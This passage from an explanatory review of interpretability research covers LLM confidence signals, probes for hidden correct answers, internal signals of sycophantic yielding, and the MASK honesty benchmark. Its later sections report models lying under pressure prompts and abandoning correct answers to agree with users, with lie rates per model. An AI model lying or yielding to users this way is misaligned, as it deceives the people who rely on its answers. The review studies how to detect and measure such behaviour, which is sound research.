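A swap experiment then tested whether the newline holds confidence or only the answer's content. The researchers replaced the newline state in each recipient trial with one from a high-confidence or low-confidence donor trial, matching the lengths of the questions and answers. If the newline held confidence, the rating should move towards the donor's, whereas if it held only content, any donor's state should disrupt the rating by about the same amount.

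The ratings moved towards the donor's, most strongly at layer 26. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline holds more than content that goes along with confidence. The swap doesn't fully establish this, because high-confidence donors may share other features, such as having questions about famous people. If they do, the model would still be basing its rating on something it had stored before the request.

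### Blocking the path from answer to score

Attention lets a token's hidden state take in information from earlier tokens, so researchers can trace the route that information takes by blocking particular attention links. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer should change the ratings if the just-in-time hypothesis is right, while blocking attention from the colon to the newline should change them if the model uses cached retrieval.

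With the full prompt, neither block changed more ratings than a control, which changed about 10%. The researchers suspected that the information was reaching the colon indirectly, through more than 100 instruction tokens in between. So they shortened the prompt to a request for a single digit from 0 to 9 and blocked links in 12 layers at a time.

Blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak around layers 30–36. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer still had no more effect than the control. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer in layers 22–28 changed about 20% of ratings. The information seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

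Kumaran and colleagues say these results rule out just-in-time computation. That is well supported for the final colon, but other results from the full prompt suggest that the instruction tokens also use the answer:

| Link blocked for all later tokens | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| To the newline | 20% |
| To the last answer token | 50% |
| To the last answer token, except from the newline | 20% |
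| To the whole answer | 70% |
| To the whole answer, except from the newline | 40% |

Letting only the newline read the answer prevented many of the changes, which confirms that the newline passes information on. But 40% of ratings still changed, so some evaluation may happen while the model reads the instructions. The researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant but not the only route in these settings.

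### More than token probabilities

The remaining question is what the stored signal contains. Kumaran and colleagues summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean, minimum and variance. They then measured how well these summaries predicted the reported confidence, using *R*², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. The contribution of the hidden state is the increase when it joins the summaries:

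$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

The six summaries together accounted for 10% of the variation, and adding the newline state at layer 40 accounted for another 38%. If the score were only a readout of the token probabilities, the newline state should have added almost nothing.

This is good evidence that reported confidence isn't just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. It may still reflect aspects of the output distribution that the six summaries miss, such as how much probability goes to other answers. The extra information in reported confidence also doesn't have to be about correctness. Reported confidence was slightly worse than the mean log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

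The follow-up study found that the score reflects only part of the information in the newline state. A probe of that state predicted with an AUROC of 0.986 whether Gemma would later call its own answer wrong. The best combination of log-probability, reported confidence and actual correctness reached 0.908.

The main findings also held for a 0–100 scale, for mathematics and MMLU questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping the newline state still worked, but removing it had no effect. The end of the model's written reasoning held similar information, which probably served as a backup.

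### A signal for accuracy that the score ignores

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked why reported confidence so often fails to match accuracy. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mainly in their base versions, with three prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem, another asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem but not to attempt it, and a joint prompt asked for both.

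The researchers trained one probe to predict the model's accuracy (the share of 50 attempts that were correct) and another to predict its reported confidence. In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe reached an *R*² of 0.55 on new questions, and the confidence probe reached 0.85. The hidden states therefore contained a useful estimate of the model's accuracy even when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

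Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. The two probes' directions had a similarity below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly orthogonal.

Orthogonal directions can carry related signals. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers that always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first is orthogonal to one that reads only the second, yet their predictions agree perfectly.

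To guard against this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence, then removed one set at a time from the hidden states. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its *R*² without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% without the confidence directions. The most closely matched combinations of the two sets still had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers. The signals are therefore largely separate but weakly related.

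#### Asking for a score and a solution together

Miao and Ungar also compared directions calculated by subtracting one average internal state from another, such as the average for low scores from the average for high scores. When the model only rated its confidence, the confidence and accuracy directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. Under the joint prompt, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

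The researchers call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as engagement instead of difficulty. The name is misleading because there was no written reasoning to interfere with the score. The joint prompt puts the score before the solution, and the researchers read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal must therefore come from how the prompt sets up the two tasks. An opposing direction also doesn't prove that scores fell as accuracy rose, for the same reason that orthogonal directions don't prove independence.

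#### Steering the score towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar then used steering to bring the score closer to the accuracy estimate. To find a direction that changes reported confidence, they added notes to the prompt, mostly instructions on how confident or cautious to be. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal states when it gave low scores from its states when it gave high scores, and averaged the differences.

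Steering along this direction changed the confidence scores as intended. On MATH, a set of competition problems, steering could raise Llama's average confidence score from 45% to 86% or lower it to 18%. A direction found on MATH also worked on factual questions, and directions found in base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

The full method has two stages. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance of solving a problem. The researchers then apply the steering strength that, on other questions, produced that score on average. They tested it on MATH, with ECE in percentage points:

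| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The error fell by a factor of about 3 to 11. But the improvement relies on a probe that researchers trained on graded answers, and steering makes the model state roughly the probe's estimate. A developer with access to the hidden states could show users that estimate directly. The experiment shows that the information was available and that steering can move the score to match it, but not that the model has learned to use that information on its own.

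### How can both findings be right?

Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe a score detached from accuracy. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the first is about what predicts the score and the second is about what predicts correct answers. A model could carefully evaluate its answer by criteria that have little to do with truth, such as how familiar the subject is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a later study of Gemma, found that the directions for correctness and for the model's decision to commit to an answer were also roughly orthogonal.

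#### Before or after the answer

The two studies also measured confidence at different moments. Gemma rated an answer it could see, whereas Miao and Ungar's models gave a score before answering. Miao and Ungar's results therefore can't show whether the models would have formed a useful evaluation after answering.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a score given before answering, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from a score given afterwards, which estimates whether that particular answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two and found that scores given afterwards were generally somewhat better. On mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The gains on factual questions were smaller.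 Timing probably explains part of the disagreement, but a score given after the answer can still be poor.

#### Model size

Gemma 3 27B, which is more than three times as large as any model Miao and Ungar tested, used both ends of the confidence scale, but smaller models often don't. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats scores stuck near the top of the scale as invalid, because rescaling can't recover information the scores don't contain.

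The confidence that smaller models report may also depend little on which answer they are rating. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing one answer with another usually had little effect on the probabilities of the different confidence scores. Training Llama to give different scores to right and wrong answers raised the AUROC of its scores on TriviaQA from 0.56 to 0.77.

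In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) selected cases where Qwen 2.5 3B was confident in a wrong answer and became much less confident when they substituted the correct one. Substituting another plausible wrong answer reduced its confidence almost as much. The gap between the logits for high and low confidence scores fell by 7.7, compared with 8.5 for the correct answer. In these cases, the score depended on whether the model had chosen the answer, and hardly at all on whether the answer was true.

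This suggests one way to combine the main findings, since a confidence score can draw on a stored response to the model's own answer and still be a poor indicator of whether that answer is correct. It may also explain why Seo and colleagues saw so little change, because the model had produced all of their substitute answers.

However, size can't be the whole explanation. Miao and Ungar used the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B for their probe comparisons, and Kumaran and colleagues also found evidence of stored confidence in the instruction-tuned version, which is the same size.

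#### Prompts and probes

Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence can produce very different scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with points deducted for wrong answers. The rank correlations between the three formats were only −0.07 to 0.25. When a model reported 90 or more, it still passed on the same question 27% of the time. A direction that predicts scores under one of these prompts may therefore be only weakly related to scores under another.

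Miao and Ungar's steering direction is also unrelated to a question's difficulty by design, because they compared high and low scores on the same question, which cancels out difficulty. The direction largely captures the difference between instructions to sound confident and instructions to sound cautious. It is therefore useful for changing the score but of little use for explaining how the model would normally arrive at one.

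The accuracy probe reads the hidden state before the model answers, so it may partly detect types of question that the model tends to get wrong. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became useful. Probes of later layers often did better. Miao and Ungar report no such comparison, so some of what they describe as the model's knowledge of its own accuracy could be information about the question.

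A direct test would train both probes on the model's internal state at the newline after a completed answer, using the same model, questions and prompt. It would then compare the probes with a classifier given only the text. Repeating the test on models of several sizes would show whether the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found tracks accuracy more closely in larger models.

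## Do hidden states hold correct answers that the model does not give?

Hidden states sometimes seem to hold a correct answer that the model doesn't give. On factual questions, a probe can rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the output probabilities do, and it occasionally gives the top rank to an answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. But part of this information is present in the output or the text. A probe that works on ordinary true and false statements also mostly fails when a model has given in to a user.

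### Early truth probes

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reviews three papers from 2023 that are the usual starting point for this research. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers (probes) on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones, and these did better than methods based on the output. Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by comparing pairs of contrasting statements. Marks and Tegmark got a usable direction from the difference between the average hidden states for true and false claims. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, later tested two open models with more realistic statements and only partly confirmed the earlier findings, because the probes had trouble with statements that a model had generated itself.

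One possible reason, suggested by Gekhman and colleagues, is that researchers made up the false statements in much of the early work, and a model often assigns such statements low probability. A probe could then score well by detecting improbable text. A model could also detect an error without representing the right answer. For example, it could represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false without representing Canberra as the capital.

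### A definition of hidden knowledge

To get around this problem, Gekhman and colleagues compare many answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer *a* with every wrong answer *b* and count how often a scoring method *S* puts the correct one higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(b)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B has to say which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores for six answers:

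| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight correct-wrong pairs. Sequence probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a success. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, even though it gives its top answer less than a 50% chance of being right. *K* depends only on the order of the answers, so a probe can have a perfect score and still be badly calibrated.

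An external scorer can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal scorer can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average *K* on those facts than every external scorer, by more than chance would explain.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. Another language model graded the sampled answers. The external scorers were sequence probability, its length-normalized version and P(True). The internal scorer was a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after a question and a candidate answer.

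The probe's training data came from 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Each correct answer was paired with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at high temperature. If the training data had been whatever the model answered, most correct examples would have come from questions the model usually gets right, and most wrong ones from questions it usually gets wrong. The probe might then have learned to detect which questions the model can answer instead of which answers are correct.

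The probe beat the best external scorer for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40% (for example, a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external scorer, which means the models could recognize some answers they were unlikely to write.

In 56% of questions, every sampled answer was wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, so the probe can rank a correct answer first even when the model would almost never write it.

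The practical benefit was smaller. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest sequence probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed many of the correct answers that the models produced, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

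### How much of this was really hidden?

The definition requires the probe to beat every external scorer, but the experiment included only three. A different prompt for P(True) might have narrowed the gap, since Kadavath and colleagues found that this measure depends on the examples in the prompt. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 graded pairs of answers, while the external scorers were trained on none.

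Gekhman and colleagues kept overlapping facts out of the training data, so the probe couldn't have memorized the test answers, but it could still have learned general cues. For instance, every correct answer in its training data matched the wording of the reference answer exactly, so the probe may have learned to favour names in that style. A fairer test would also train a classifier on the same examples, using only the output probabilities and the text.

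The answers that never appeared in the samples are the best evidence for hidden knowledge. The probe could have learned to score probable answers higher, because the correct answers in its training data were the ones the model preferred and the wrong ones were high-temperature samples. But such a probe would have ranked an answer near the bottom if the model almost never writes it.

#### Information that the output already contains

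Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much information a probe adds beyond the output logits. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time.

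The model's margin of "yes" over "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe on its hidden states. Its answers looked far less informed than its hidden states because the margin was positive for every conclusion, though it tended to be larger for valid ones. For example, if the margin is 6 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one, the model answers "yes" to both, but subtracting 4.5 from each margin makes both answers correct. Subtracting one fitted number from every margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect.

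| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model was less accurate than the middle one partly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". In the two larger models, the probe added almost nothing to the margin.

This result shows that comparing a probe with a model's written answers can greatly exaggerate how much is hidden, but it doesn't refute the finding of Gekhman and colleagues. *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change that order. Checking a logical argument is also a different task from recalling who wrote a book.

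Some of the probe's information came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817. They also had models write their own conclusions. A classifier that used ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, did at least as well as the probes on these, because many of the wrong conclusions were visibly incomplete.

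#### Information that another model also has

If a probe detects a model's own knowledge, it should work better on that model's hidden states than on another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The probes used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether a particular model would answer it correctly.

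Probes usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's hidden states as from the model's own. One reason is that the models tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will succeed also works well for Llama. On the remaining factual questions, where one model was right and the other wrong, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, but there was no such advantage in mathematics. The probes never saw an answer, so they predicted whether a model would succeed, not which answer was correct.

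#### Recall and truth

A probe may also detect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. That association can lead a model to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

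The researchers sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking attention to the subject's name. They classed an error as driven by an association with the subject if blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. For Llama, detection methods had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. The sorting explains part of the difference, since it selects errors that resemble correct answers on one internal measurement. But these errors also resembled correct answers on other internal measurements not used in the sorting.

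Association errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects, which are the ones people ask about most, and 1% of answers about the least popular. They were less common than other errors in both groups.

### Do truth probes work when a model yields to a user?

When a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, its hidden states might still represent the new answer as false. To test this in Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues first trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and generally worked well on the others.

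To test yielding, the researchers first had the model answer science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then asked each question again, adding a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They collected cases in which the model switched to the user's answer, and paired each with a version of the same prompt in which the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both versions, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

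Probes that worked on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95. The hidden states therefore did distinguish answers the model had reached by itself from those it had adopted to agree with the user, but the earlier probes didn't detect the difference. The successful probe shows only that something is wrong with the new answer and doesn't recover the old one.

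In another test, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as a lie. On this test, a probe of literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that detected departures from the user's request should have one near 1. The ordinary probes again scored about 0.55, so neither description fits them well.

#### Can one probe cover every case?

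A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specialized ones, and that training on one kind of statement fails to find the general ones. However, each hidden state in this model contains 8,192 numbers, so the probe could also have done well by adding up separate cues for false facts and for yielding, without the model having one signal for both. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general directions may be mixtures of specialized ones. In either case, a developer who wants to detect yielding needs examples of yielding to train on.

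The researchers could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new data. Ordinary cosine similarity was a mediocre predictor (*R*² of 0.56), but a version that takes account of how the hidden states vary was nearly perfect (0.98):

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

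Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, so its success at predicting transfer is unsurprising. It also avoids the earlier problem with orthogonal probes, because those that make identical predictions get a value of 1.

#### Training and confidence

Later training seems to make a model's hidden states for sycophantic answers differ even more from those for other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In Qwen 2.5, the same pattern appeared only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes more strongly. They suggest that this change in the hidden states may explain why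 chat models are more sycophantic. However, the earlier flip-rate experiments gave conflicting results on whether chat models are more sycophantic, and a change in hidden states doesn't by itself show what caused a change in behaviour.

Steering had little effect on answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding one of the specialized truth directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while adding a general direction lowered it by 0.07. Users' suggestions often shift this difference by several logits, so steering of this strength would rarely stop a suggestion from changing the model's answer.

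Confidence did predict which answers the model kept. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer under pressure on only 8.5% of questions. It did so less often when it had been more confident in its original answer, and when that answer was correct. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model is less likely to change an answer with a larger margin when the suggestion is in the same prompt as the question.

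### Does the correct answer form before the model gives it up?

A model that yields might first settle on the correct answer and then replace it in a later layer. Alternatively, the user's opinion might prevent the correct answer from forming in the first place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point of change in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix multiplication to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. This gives a logit for each answer option at every layer, which they rescaled so that the lowest option scores 0 and the highest 1:

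$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

If the four options have logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their scores are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The rescaling makes layers comparable but hides the size of the lead, because the top option scores 1 whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10.

With an ordinary MMLU question, neither the correct answer nor a chosen wrong one stood out in the first ten layers, and the correct one pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19. When the user stated a belief in the wrong answer, that answer took the lead at about layer 19, and the correct answer never had a strong lead before then. Despite the word "overridden" in the paper's title, it looks more like the user's statement kept the correct answer from gaining a strong lead than like it replaced an answer the model had already settled on.

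The hidden states may still have contained information about the correct answer, because the logit lens detects only what the final matrix can convert into token scores. A trained probe can find information stored in other forms, as the one trained on sycophantic answers did.

Wang and colleagues also swapped hidden states between prompts with and without the user's opinion. Inserting the state from the neutral prompt reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap made the model give sycophantic answers to neutral prompts. They made the swap at the model's last layer, layer 32, where the hidden state directly determines the output, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the change begins.

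In reasoning models, hidden states can also show how strongly the model favours the user's answer as it reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used the hidden state at the end of each sentence to predict the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the user's wrong one. The predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in this difference in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. In another model, Falcon-H1R, classifiers given only the written text detected sycophancy better than probes of the hidden states did.

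### Is there one internal signal for yielding?

Even within yielding, a probe for one kind may miss another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In their conversations, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, a scripted assistant corrected the claim or stayed neutral, and the user pushed back. Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the next reply. The researchers trained probes to tell replies that gave in from replies that held firm:

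| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC in Gemma | AUROC in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to use much the same signal for opinions and facts, while Llama's signals are more distinct. The steering directions for the two were also similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, but not in Llama, where it was −0.11. Adjusting the two directions separately in Llama reduced yielding on opinions to 7% of replies, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. The difference was smaller for facts, at 9% compared with 11%.

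The probes read the hidden state at the end of each reply, when the text already showed whether the model had given in. Their high scores are therefore no evidence of hidden knowledge. The useful finding is that a detector or steering direction developed on one model may not work on another, even if both models appear to behave the same way.

### Can a probe give better confidence scores than the model?

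A probe can be useful if it gives a better estimate of whether the stated answer is right, even if it doesn't reveal a hidden answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about news events, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. The model reads news articles, reasons, and then gives an answer with a probability.

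The model was overconfident. When it stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe trained to predict correctness from the hidden states had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Its advantage was a more accurate scale, which a simple correction of the stated probabilities might also have provided. In two GLM models without this special training, the probe's advantage was larger:

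| Model | ECE of stated probability | ECE of probe | AUROC of stated probability | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

In some cases the model's reasoning had already revealed its answer or a probability, which could have helped the probe. Without those cases, the probe for GLM-4.5-Air was still clearly better at ranking forecasts, but the difference for GLM-4.7-Flash could have been due to chance.

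Probes also detected some influences that were missing from the written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. The influence could also be seen without a probe, from the change in the stated probability.

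A test on competition mathematics did include corrected versions of the other confidence measures. With the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, against 0.270 for the best alternative. In a version trained to report calibrated confidence, the model's stated confidence, after correction, had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

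## Can a lie be told from a mistake when only the text is available?

A lie can only partly be told from a mistake when only the text is available. A researcher can ask the same question again without pressure and see whether the false answer contradicts what the model usually says. If it does, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the text rarely shows whether the model lied, played a role that the prompt assigned, or changed what it treats as true.

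A model writing as a press officer might state that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%, when it was 11.4%. The model may have the wrong figure, or it may give the right one whenever it has no reason to misstate it. With a closed model, outsiders often have only the text, so they have to ask the model more questions to tell which is true.

### How the MASK benchmark works

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this idea into a test with 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive.

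Each item concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a pressure prompt that gives it an incentive to say something false. The researchers then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details.

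A second language model, the judge, reads every reply and records which version of the proposition it asserts, if any. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as an assertion. If the neutral answers disagree, or the model replies that it doesn't know, the item is marked "no belief". Otherwise, a program measures honesty by comparing the pressured answer with the neutral ones, and accuracy by comparing the neutral ones with the truth.

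Suppose the pressure prompt asks the model to write for a campaign that claims to have ended poverty. These are the possible outcomes:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "above 5%" | "Above 5%" | Honest | Accurate |
| All "above 5%" | "Below 5%" | Lie | Accurate |
| All "above 5%" | "Poverty has many causes" | Evasion | Accurate |
| All "below 5%" | "Below 5%" | Honest | Inaccurate |
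| All "below 5%" | "Above 5%" | Lie | Inaccurate |
| All "below 5%" | "Poverty has many causes" | Evasion | Inaccurate |
| Mixed, or "I don't know" | Anything | No belief | No belief |

If the true figure is above 5%, a model that says "below 5%" everywhere is mistaken but honest. A model that says "above 5%" only under pressure counts as lying, even though that answer is true, because it contradicts the model's own neutral answers. Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking the intent behind each reply.

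The judge is a source of error. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated results matched their labels 86.4% of the time, so differences of a few points between models may mean little.

### Which scenarios concern known facts

MASK has six types of scenario, and they don't all test facts that a model has to recall:

| Scenario | Source of pressure | Must the model recall the fact? |
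|---|---|---|
| Known facts | A situation gives the model a reason to deny a widely documented fact | Yes |
| Doubling down | A user questions a falsehood the model has already stated | Yes |
| Fabricated statistics | The task calls for a false or invented number | Yes |
| Continuations | A user wants more of a draft that contains falsehoods | Yes |
| Disinformation | A user asks for misinformation | Yes |
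| Provided facts | The system prompt reveals a fact privately and encourages a false account | No |

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one scenario in which the model is an attorney protecting a client's image and another in which it is a travel agent on commission. The "provided facts" items have no neutral questions because the prompt contains the truth. A false answer there can't come from ignorance, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training. Continuations and disinformation do involve recalled facts, but the model is writing false text at someone's request, which is quite different from deceiving the person it is talking to.

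### Larger models were more accurate but not more honest

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Most lied on more than a third of items, and Grok 2 lied on 63%. The table gives results for seven models, as percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the others. "Neither" combines evasion and no belief, and the final column gives honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies combined.

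| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.8 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 68.7 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 32.1 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.0 | 23.2 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 64 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 18 |

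Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. But the honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so a model can also score well by evading questions or by having no stable answer to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score, 86.9%, although it was openly honest on only 13.9% of items.

A reader of the online summary of *The MASK Benchmark* raised this problem and proposed comparing only honest answers with lies, as the last column does. By that measure, honesty still falls with size in Qwen 2.5 but not in Llama 3.1, where the share is 44% at 8 billion parameters, 38% at 70 billion and 44% at 405 billion. When Ren and colleagues removed the items without a belief, the negative correlation across models weakened but remained. In a footnote to the summary, they write that they are confident honesty doesn't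 improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

A single run also misses many lies. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the prompts that produced at least one lie, the rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% for GPT-4o and from 26.6% to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Later scores

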